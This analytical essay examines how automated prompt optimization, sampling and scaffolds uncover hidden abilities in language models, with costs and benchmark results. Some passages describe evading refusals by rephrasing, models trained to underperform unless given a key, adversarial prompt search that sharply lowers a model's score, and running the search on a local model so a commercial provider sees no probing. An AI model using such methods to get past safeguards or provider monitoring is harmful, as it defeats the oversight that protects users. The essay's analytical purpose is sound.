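# How automated prompting and probing erode the obscurity of AI capabilities

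## What it means for an AI ability to be obscure

An AI language model can have abilities that nobody has noticed. Developers test for the skills they expect or fear, users ask for whatever occurs to them, and together they try only a small part of the possible inputs. An ability that nobody has asked for, or that nobody knows how to bring out, does no harm in the meantime. *Capability obscurity* is this protection, which exists only because people do not know that an ability is there or how to bring it out.

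If a model has a hazardous ability that nobody has found, the people it could hurt are safe from it until someone finds it. How long that takes depends largely on how much time and money the search takes. A person used to have to think up each request, type it in and read the answer, but software can now do all three. Getting a model to show an ability it has is called *elicitation*. Its methods include prompts (the text a user gives the model), tools, repeated sampling and further training.

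### Why developers do not know all that a model can do

A programmer who writes a tax calculator knows what it does because she wrote each step. The developers of a language model instead write a training procedure, which processes very large amounts of text and adjusts the connections inside a neural network until its predictions improve. The model acquires its skills through that process, and the developers don't get a list of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, concluded that researchers cannot yet explain in terms humans can understand how these systems arrive at their outputs, which makes it hard to predict what a system can do. According to its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and one model has so many applications that comprehensive testing before release is very difficult.

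Tests can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. The 2026 edition uses the term "evaluation gap" mostly for tests that overstate how useful a system is in practice, but for obscurity, understating ability matters more. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) can come out too low because bringing out a model's best performance is expensive. Anthropic's experiment with a C compiler cost about $20,000, and the paper's own experiment with an iOS app cost about $1,000. Nobody spends that much on each of several hundred benchmark tasks. Benchmarks also report an average, whereas someone worried about a hazard wants to know the most a system can do under favourable conditions.

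The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in ordinary use and what it does under the best known elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes from this gap that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it states how the testers tried to elicit the ability. The audit cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, that models that fail when simply asked a question often succeed when given tools and supporting software.

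Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, goes further than a benchmark because the testers can adapt to what they see, but it still samples only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. It also says that the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the available tools all affect what it finds.

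### Four reasons why an ability goes unused

The simplest reason an AI ability is obscure is that nobody has thought of it. Unlike a calculator, which shows every function on its keys, a chat window shows only an empty box, and what it does depends on what someone asks for. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request to rewrite an appliance's installation instructions for a five-year-old. No designer added that feature, and no menu lists it. A harmful ability can likewise go untested because no tester has imagined it.

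People may also want a result without being able to picture or phrase the request that would produce it. Subramonyam and colleagues call this the *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt written with foresight of how the model's abilities could serve it. The term extends an older scheme from interface design, which has a gulf of execution (getting the machine to do something) and a gulf of evaluation (understanding what it has done). Natural language narrows the gulf of execution because there are no commands to learn, but users must still form the intention itself, which is hard.

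Their running example is a toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" gets something generic. A better request says that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, that the speech should last about five minutes, and that it should be warm, with a humorous twist and a wish about golf. To write that second request the user has to do some of the planning that a speechwriter does. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the difficulty into three gaps:

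- the *capability gap*: the user cannot work out how to set the goal, or the steps towards it, so that the model can accomplish the task (despite the name, the shortfall is in the user's plan and not in the model);
- the *instruction gap*: the user has a plan but does not know which words will convey it, and slight changes of wording can change the output a good deal;
- the *intentionality gap*: the user has no clear idea of what a good result would look like, and so cannot tell whether the model could do better.

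Trial and error helps less than one might hope, because people fix on the first output they see and polish it, missing better answers that differ more from it. This account is a theory based on cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, with writing as its main case, and it does not measure how much ability people leave unused. The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2023, though. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge for designers, because users benefit from better models only as far as they can harness them. The argument applies to harmful purposes too. Someone with such a purpose and little knowledge of the field faces the same empty box and also cannot tell whether the answer is any good.

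Sometimes an ability goes unused because someone has locked it. Researchers train some models to perform badly unless the input contains a particular key, to test whether others can recover the ability.

The remaining reason, and the one most people encounter, is that the developer knows about the ability and restricts access to it by training the model to refuse and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

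Strictly, an ability is obscure only if nobody has thought of it or if users cannot picture or phrase it. When an ability is behind a lock or a guard, somebody knows it is there. The input that would get past a guard may itself be obscure, which is why people easily confuse guarded abilities with obscure ones. The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. If a search program opens a lock that a researcher built, it has found an ability whose existence and form the researcher already knew. That is evidence about how well search works when there is a target, but weaker evidence about abilities that nobody suspects.

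### Obscure or absent

In all four cases the model has the ability. If a model lacks an ability, no prompt can bring it out. Developers can try to prevent a model from learning a harmful ability by removing harmful material from the training data. They can also try to suppress an ability after training, which is called "unlearning", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says current unlearning methods may not be robust. A model may therefore appear to lack an ability that it still has.

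An obscure ability looks the same from outside as an absent one, because in both cases people try to get the model to do something and fail. What distinguishes the two is also an open question. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers test for capabilities without having examined what it means to say that a model can do something.

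Research on training models to reason offers a workable way to define obscurity in terms of probability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether the model can realistically produce a correct answer at all. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts looks incapable to someone who asks once, but someone who asks 300 times and can recognise a correct answer has about a 95% chance of finding one.

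The paper counts a question as within the model's range if p exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the 95% upper limit on the true success rate when K attempts all fail, which is about 3/K. With 128 attempts, that limit is 2.3%, and the paper treats tasks below it as beyond the model for practical purposes. A task that the model solves once in 200 attempts is therefore within range under the loosest of the first paper's thresholds but beyond the model under the 2.3% rule. Both conventions are sensible for studying training, but neither is safe for ruling out a hazardous ability. If an ability appears in one of every thousand answers, a test of 128 samples has about an 88% chance of missing it.

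It is also possible to credit a model with an ability that its surroundings supply. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for finding software flaws around a very small language model (1.2 billion parameters) and tested it on a target with nine planted weaknesses. The pipeline found all nine. Without the pipeline's hand-made parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by making the program crash, though it named the right line of code for two. Most of the ability was in the hand-made parts, but an observer who saw only the first result might think that good elicitation had revealed a hidden ability in the model. The distinction may matter little for practical danger, since anyone who has the pipeline has the ability, but it matters a lot for obscurity because somebody had to build the ability rather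 than find it.

### What discovery costs

The *discovery cost* of an ability is the total expense of finding it and confirming it. A simple formula helps to show which parts of that expense matter. It is a piece of bookkeeping made for the present purpose, and no published source stands behind it:

C = F + (g + r + v)/q

F is the set-up cost of writing the search program, learning enough about the field and deciding what to look for. Each trial costs g to propose, r to run and v to verify, and has probability q of revealing the ability. If the trials are independent and all have the same chance of success, a searcher needs 1/q of them on average, so the cost per trial is divided by q.

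Suppose that q is one in 10,000, that proposing and running a trial together cost ten cents, and that F is small enough to ignore. If checking is free, because a program can tell at once whether the answer works, the expected cost is $1,000. If an expert has to examine every answer for $50, it is 10,000 × $50.10, or $501,000. Nothing about the model or the prompts has changed between the two figures. (These are averages. A searcher has about a 37% chance of still having nothing after 10,000 trials, and about 5% after 30,000.)

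Cheap screening closes most of that gap. Suppose an automatic judge checks every answer for one cent and passes only the most promising 1% to the expert. The expert then reads about 100 answers instead of 10,000, and the total cost falls to $6,100, made up of $1,000 for the trials, $100 for the judge and $5,000 for the expert. This assumes that the judge never discards a real success. If it discards half of them, the search takes twice as long and costs $12,200, which is still about a fortieth of the cost without screening. A mediocre judge is therefore worth using, provided that its mistakes are not systematic. If it always rejects the kind of answer the searcher wants, q falls to zero and the search cannot succeed on any budget.

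Trials can also be expensive. For an ability that shows only when an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) works on long tasks, r may be closer to the $1,000 of the iOS experiment than to ten cents. Even with a q of one in a hundred, the search would then cost $100,000, not counting the cost of checking the results.

The formula applies only to the first discovery. In it, q is the probability that the searcher tries a suitable prompt multiplied by the probability that the model's answer to that prompt shows the ability. If one prompt in 1,000 is suitable and a suitable prompt works one time in ten, the discoverer needs 10,000 trials on average, while anyone who copies the prompt needs ten. A prompt is text, so it is easy to copy, and anyone who receives it can skip the search and its set-up. They still have to recognise a good answer, which can take a lot of work.

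The formula assumes that the searcher would recognize a success, so it works poorly for an ability that nobody has thought of. In that case, there is no target to give to the judge, and F has to include the unknown amount of effort needed to come up with the idea.

### The argument over security by obscurity

Cryptographers and security engineers have long argued about this sort of protection. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

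After a leak, users can change a key in a moment, but they cannot easily change the whole design. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, argues that each additional secret a system depends on makes it more fragile. An undiscovered ability is a bad secret by this standard, because the developer has no key to replace if a prompt that brings it out starts to circulate. The developer must instead add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, with which anyone can run a copy), it cannot withdraw the model.

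*Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) extends the argument from ciphers to flaws in software and hardware. It argues that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. In parts of the hacker world, people gain status by revealing holes, so knowledge of them spreads fast there, while defenders who keep quiet leave one another ignorant. The text is short and more a statement of position than a study. Bellovin and Bush circulated it as an individual Internet-Draft, which expired without becoming a standard.

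*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) grants that hiding how a system works can, in a technical sense, protect it, since attackers first have to figure the system out. But it argues that relying on obscurity as the main protection is risky at best and at worst creates a false sense of security. It also notes that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack somebody found, so keeping quiet about one attack leaves the system exposed to others. The paper is about openness in AI, not undiscovered abilities, but its reasoning applies to those too. An ability does not depend on any single prompt, so a developer who blocks the one prompt that became public may leave many others that work.

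*Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that obscurity is useful because it delays attackers. Its author had helped spread the slogan against obscurity in the early 1990s, but thought people had come to misuse it. One aim of security is to make attackers do more work, and obscurity does this. Most systems in use contain flaws that nobody has found yet, and their users are safer until someone finds them. An attacker who has to probe may also reveal himself. On this view, obscurity fails when people try to keep a flaw secret indefinitely after someone has discovered it.

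Both sides are right about software, and their positions are closer than their slogans. But the case for delay depends on two conditions that AI models do not always meet. First, probing gives an attacker away only if someone is watching, which a company can do when the model runs on its own servers but not when a stranger runs a copy at home. Second, delay helps defenders only if they use it to make repairs. In the software disputes, the owner often knew of the flaw and was keeping quiet about it. With an obscure ability, the developer may know no more than the attacker, and defenders cannot start repairs until one of them has looked for the ability.

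In a September 2008 comment on the CERIAS post, Ed Felten wrote that one can calculate the odds that an adversary will guess a random key, but there is no hope of calculating the odds that he will guess which algorithm you use. The q in the formula for discovery cost can't be calculated either, so nobody knows its value before the discovery. Failed searches put a ceiling on it, but only for the kinds of prompt that the searchers tried.

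## Prompts written by machines

In 2022, one added sentence roughly quadrupled the arithmetic scores of a language model already in use. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left the models' training unchanged and put the words "Let's think step by step" after each question, where the model's answer begins. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, and to 70.1% when the researchers also sampled many answers and took the most common one.

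The sentence gets the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Other researchers had already obtained such reasoning by putting worked examples in the prompt, and with eight of those text-davinci-002 scored even higher on MultiArith, at 93.0%. With eight ordinary examples, which showed questions and answers but no working, it scored only 33.8%. A careful tester who used ordinary examples would have missed more than half of what the model could do on this test.

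Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence didn't help on commonsense questions. Some of its apparent benefit on other tasks was due to format. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the score rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing should get about half of those right, so 12.8% cannot be a fair measure of the model's ability. With a different phrase for extracting the final answer, the score rose from 53.8% to 87.8%.

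The arithmetic ability had been there all along, and users lacked the words that would bring it out. People found those words by hand.

### Handing the search to a model

*Prompt optimization* is automatic search for the wording that makes a fixed model score highest on a task. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it propose instructions that might have produced them. It then tests the instructions on the target model and keeps the one that produces the most correct answers. To save money, it tests every instruction briefly and only the promising ones further.

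APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks in the main test. APE also found a better version of the step-by-step sentence, which raised text-davinci-002's score from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The original sentence had already raised the MultiArith score by 61 points.

APE mostly made its proposals in one batch. OPRO, the method of *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), works in rounds. In each round, the model is given past instructions and their scores and tries to write a better instruction. OPRO's best instructions beat human-designed prompts by up to 8% on GSM8K, but results depended heavily on which model wrote the instructions. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the procedure with smaller models and often got worse results than with the plain step-by-step sentence from 2022. For LLaMa-2-70b, the search settled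 on the phrase "The correlation is present", which scored 27.98%, against 39.35% for the step-by-step sentence.

### How GEPA works

OPRO's model learns only that one instruction scored 61 and another 64, and has to guess why. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) also gives the model a record of what happened in each trial. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the method, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published it in 2026. Its user supplies a system with simple starting prompts, a set of tasks, a way to score answers and a limit on the number of *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. The search then repeats a cycle:

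1. GEPA picks one of the prompts it has collected so far and runs it on three training tasks. It keeps the model's reasoning, any tool calls and their results, the score, and text feedback such as a compiler's error message or a list of the rules an answer broke.
2. A language model reads this record next to the current prompt, works out what went wrong or right, and writes a revised prompt.
3. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three tasks and discards it if the score has not improved.
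4. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new prompt on the whole validation set (a separate group of tasks, up to 300 in these experiments) and adds it to the collection.

When the limit is reached, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set. The model's weights never change.

If the program always picks the prompt with the best average in step 1, it tends to keep refining one idea until the budget runs out. GEPA chooses from the *Pareto frontier* instead. A prompt is on the frontier if no other prompt is at least as good on every validation task and better on at least one. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves 1 and 2. C is not on the frontier, because A solves the same tasks and also task 3. B is on it, although its average is no higher than C's, because only B solves task 4. GEPA then picks from the frontier at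 random, weighting each prompt by the number of tasks on which it has the top score, so it would revise A three times in five and B twice in five.

An optional step called Merge combines improvements from different branches when a system has several prompts. For example, it can take the improved prompt for writing search queries from one branch and the improved prompt for summarising the results from another. Merge gave a small further gain with GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, but made results worse with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The frontier had a clearer benefit, with an average gain of 12.4 points over four tasks with Qwen3 8B, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the current best prompt.

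Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two rivals. MIPROv2 was then a leading prompt optimizer, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and it had 24,000 rollouts for each task. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

| Task | Start | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
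|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (strict rules for the output) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
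| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The researchers matched GEPA's rollout budget to MIPROv2's on each task, which ranged from 2,270 to 6,926 rollouts, so GEPA's lead does not come from extra trials. The lead also held with GPT-4.1 Mini, where the average rose from 53.0% to 58.7% with MIPROv2 and to 65.2% with GEPA.

The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. That figure matches the result on IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But a searcher can't know at that point that no better prompt will follow, and the run continued to 3,593. GEPA's full budget was, on average, about a sixth of GRPO's. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so the 24,000 given to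 GRPO may not show the best it can do, though GRPO still beat GEPA on AIME.

### What a search costs

In the GPT-4.1 Mini experiments, GEPA cost $86 for all six tasks, or about $14 a task, and MIPROv2 cost $76. If those GEPA runs used about as many rollouts as the table lists, roughly 23,600 in total, each rollout cost a little over a third of a cent. At that price, the 24,000 rollouts used for reinforcement learning would cost about $87 for one task and $524 for all six. This rough estimate understates the cost of reinforcement learning because it leaves out the hardware for changing the weights. It also assumes access to the weights, which users of a commercial model don't have.

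The discovery cost was low partly because GEPA used the reflecting model to revise prompts only 21 to 92 times per task. Checking cost almost nothing because software scored the answers. If an expert had needed to examine each answer for $50, the same 3,936 rollouts would have cost about $197,000 instead of $14. Most of GEPA's budget goes on validation, so the total depends more on the cost of checking each answer than on the cost of generating each revision.

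Someone can also search for a prompt on one model and then use it on another. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini, unchanged, the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Anyone can run Qwen3 8B on their own machine, so somebody could run thousands of trials there and send the commercial model only the finished prompt, leaving the company that runs it no probing to notice. The experiment covered only ordinary tasks, though, so it is weak evidence of how well prompts for harmful tasks would transfer.

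### Why the search sometimes finds nothing

On some tasks, prompt search yields almost nothing however long it runs. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, traced this to noise. Candidate prompts get different scores partly because some are better and partly because a model gives different answers to the same question each time. For N candidates, each tested M times on one question, the expected variance of the measured scores is

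[(N − 1)/N²] · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where pₙ is the true chance that the model answers correctly with prompt n, and p̄ is the average of those chances. The term on the left is luck, and more tests shrink it. The term on the right is the real difference between the prompts, which is what the search needs to see.

If a prompt gives the model an even chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, and the program tries each question once, the measured score will typically be off by about nine percentage points. If the best candidate is truly two points better than the rest, the search will mostly pick prompts that scored well by luck. Reducing the typical error to one point would require 2,500 answers for every candidate.

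More questions do not always help either. A prompt that helps with geometry may hurt with number theory, and over a mixed set these differences cancel out, leaving the candidate prompts with similar average scores. Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME, where a four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% before GEPA and 46.9% after it, and reinforcement learning on the prompt-writing model did no better. They then trained on only a few questions, chosen because candidate prompts scored very differently on them. With two questions from the 2024 exam, the Qwen model reached 54.0% on the 2025 exam and rose from 54.4% to 62.2% on the 2026 exam.

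Those are the best results of several attempts. Another pair of questions gave 50.1% on the 2025 exam, training on one particular question lowered the score to 45.0%, and with a smaller model the best pair added little more than a point. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with every question, training on so few questions backfired and the full set worked better. The method didn't save computing either, because each candidate prompt still had to produce about 30 answers, spread over two questions instead of thirty. The researchers allowed three days on four H100 processors.

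The winning AIME prompt instructs the model to write down its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, as if it were a person thinking aloud. This is close to a very long version of the familiar prompt "Let's think step by step". The idea came partly from the researchers, who had asked the prompt-writing model for instructions to reason like a human. GEPA's prompt for the same exam contained facts about particular geometry problems, which looked like notes on the training questions.

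### Cheaper validation and better evidence

Validation takes most of the budget, so it is the obvious place to cut. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) collected 100 candidate prompts, admitting each after a test on three questions, and ran full validation on only 20 of them. With 300 validation questions, that required 6,000 scored answers, compared with 9,000 for GEPA, which had 30 full validations. When a small neural network chose which prompts to validate, the average over five benchmarks was still higher than GEPA's, at 45.7% against 43.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and 22.8% against 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

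The saving of a third applies only to validation. Zhou and Cheng also timed the whole process, with 20 validations for each method, and theirs was faster in eight of ten cases. It took about half an hour on the quickest benchmark and more than six hours on the slowest. The savings are useful, but 6,000 scored answers is still within the range of GEPA's original totals. Replacing weight training with written reflection sharply reduced the number of scored answers needed, and the 2026 work has so far made only smaller reductions.

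Prompt search was unreliable in the same experiments. GEPA beat the plain starting prompt in only five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and MIPROv2 in six. On BBEH, a set of hard reasoning puzzles, GEPA lowered the Qwen model's score from 25.2% to 21.1%. The models were small and had to write the prompt revisions as well as solve the tasks, so stronger models may do better, as they did with OPRO.

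Results also depend on what the reflecting model reads. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), Zhou and Cheng gave it nine kinds of evidence on five datasets. Showing it only the failures worked best, raising scores by 8.0 points on average. Most of that gain came from one maths benchmark, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same approach lowered the score by 3.1 points. The highest GPQA score came from a run that kept its starting prompt, so its gain over the starting score was due to chance. On HotpotQA, six of the nine runs ended with their starting prompt.

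When the reflecting model was given only the task description and the current prompt, with no examples, the average gain was 1.4 points. Even then, the search used answers with known scores to choose the final prompt.

### The task has to come first

Every method above requires someone who knows which ability to look for. APE needs examples of correct answers. GEPA needs training tasks and a score, preferably with written feedback. Agrawal and colleagues used 111 to 150 training tasks for most of its benchmarks, plus 111 to 300 more for validation. Anyone who can assemble such a set already has a fairly exact idea of the ability. Prompt search therefore helps mainly with the instruction gap, where a user knows the goal but not the wording, and is less useful for discovering unknown abilities.

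The searcher does not need the skill, however, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. In an early experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level code for a new AMD processor. After ten rounds of corrections, its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average, so a tester would reasonably have concluded that it couldn't do the job. With one prompt written by GEPA, the same set-up reached 26.85%. The searcher only had to compile the code and measure how it ran. Some of this gain came from technical manuals, since the feedback could include passages from them, but with the manuals and without GEPA, the set-up reached only 16.33%.

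A search can also find something nobody had in mind, as long as it affects the score. When the researchers reversed GEPA's goal, so that it looked for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025, it found one that cut the score from 76% to 10%. The researchers had told GEPA to look for failures, but they understood the cause of this one only when they read the answers and saw an odd interaction between irrelevant facts and a formatting rule.

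A prompt found on one task can also improve results on others. The 2022 sentence raised scores on coin flips and word puzzles as well as arithmetic, and the AIME prompt helped on other maths exams. In each case, people saw the gain because they already had the other tests and ran them.

When a task is known and can be scored automatically, the need to find the right wording now does little to keep an ability hidden. At about $14 a task, prompt search on a thousand tasks would cost around $14,000, and most of the work would be thinking of the tasks and writing a way to score each one. Many hazardous abilities have no safe automatic score, so an expert or a laboratory would have to check the results. The searches described here changed only the prompts, not the tools or agent design, and all of them had a fixed task.

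## Tools and scaffolds that raise a fixed model's scores

Besides the wording of a prompt, people can change a model's *scaffold* (also called a harness), which consists of the tools, memory and control code that turn the model into an agent. The scaffold determines which programs the model can run, how much of its earlier work it can see and when it has to stop.

On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks at a computer's command line, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, and 81.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, took these scores from the benchmark's leaderboard but could not reproduce ForgeCode's score with its public code. With the same model, the next-best scaffold written by people scored 75.3%, still 17 points above Claude Code.

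### Gains measured in training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may represent a much larger improvement than ten points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute (the computation spent on training a model) to get the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% on its own and 55% with a web browser. If the model would need five times the training compute to reach 55% without the browser, the browser's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

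They reviewed techniques that people apply after a model's initial training, and sorted them into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser that the model learns to use;
- prompting, such as adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning;
- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it;
- solution choice, where the system generates many answers and picks one;
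- data, meaning ways to produce better material for further training.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained further to use five tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. The extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

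When a technique needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, 1% of which is $500,000. Some techniques need no further training but cost more to run. The agent scaffold LATS had a gain of at least 10 on programming problems, but it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run on each problem.

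Davidson and colleagues reviewed other people's results rather than running their own experiments. They often estimated a gain by finding a larger model that the enhanced one had beaten, and they say they do not have high confidence in any single estimate. Researchers also tend to publish techniques that worked, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is. Each figure applies to only one kind of test, because a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas five times the training compute helps with almost everything. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't show how much a scaffold adds today.

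The argument about who can make these improvements has held up better. Very few organisations can pay for a frontier training run, but many can afford to improve an existing model, perhaps in ways its developer did not expect. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer starts protective measures at a level of ability below the one it considers hazardous.

### Two weeks of work on a cyber agent

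The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks trying to improve a leading model's hacking performance with a better scaffold. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its staff rewrote the system prompt, improved the tool the model uses to run commands and changed the agent's design to suit longer tasks. The success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best new scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that a non-optimised one used.

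In the formula for discovery cost, the two weeks count towards F, the set-up cost, and the saving in tokens reduces r, the cost of running a trial. The total saving exceeds the set-up cost if somebody runs enough trials. The size of the gain is less certain than it looks, because AISI describes the test tasks in two ways. In the main text, it reports that performance improved on the "development set", but in a caption it says that staff tuned on a separate set. If they tuned and tested on the same tasks, the scaffold would probably improve performance less on new ones.

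A scaffold also limits how long the model may work. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, a company that runs similar tests, gave models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Models released in November 2025 made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, a run cost around $10 on average and always under $60, so one more attempt is cheap, but testing a whole set of tasks several times becomes expensive.

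Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. There was no obvious place to stop.

### One model with two scores

The largest recent gap in scores between two scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

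The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the only thing it preserves between requests is the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when a conversation gets too long, it replaces the earlier part with a condensed version (called compaction).

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the results for all of them, with the total cost of each test (rounded here to the nearest $100):

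| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 35.9 points higher in the adapter than in the standard harness. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored far higher in the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness, and it cost less to run.

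ARC Prize tested one model in two ways and published both scores on the day the model launched, so the gap between them is not growth over time. Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which the site's own launch coverage had also made. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for the earlier model to 62.7% for the new one.

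OpenAI's staff had found the likely cause of the gap two months earlier, when they looked into Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol could no longer see its early moves. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to a sixth of the previous length. OpenAI has a commercial interest in having people test its models with its own features, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself, and those results support the same conclusion.

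Both settings are documented features that any developer can use, but people had missed how much they mattered. Staff who knew how the model had been trained to work discovered this by reading some game logs. After that, everyone else could learn it with almost no effort.

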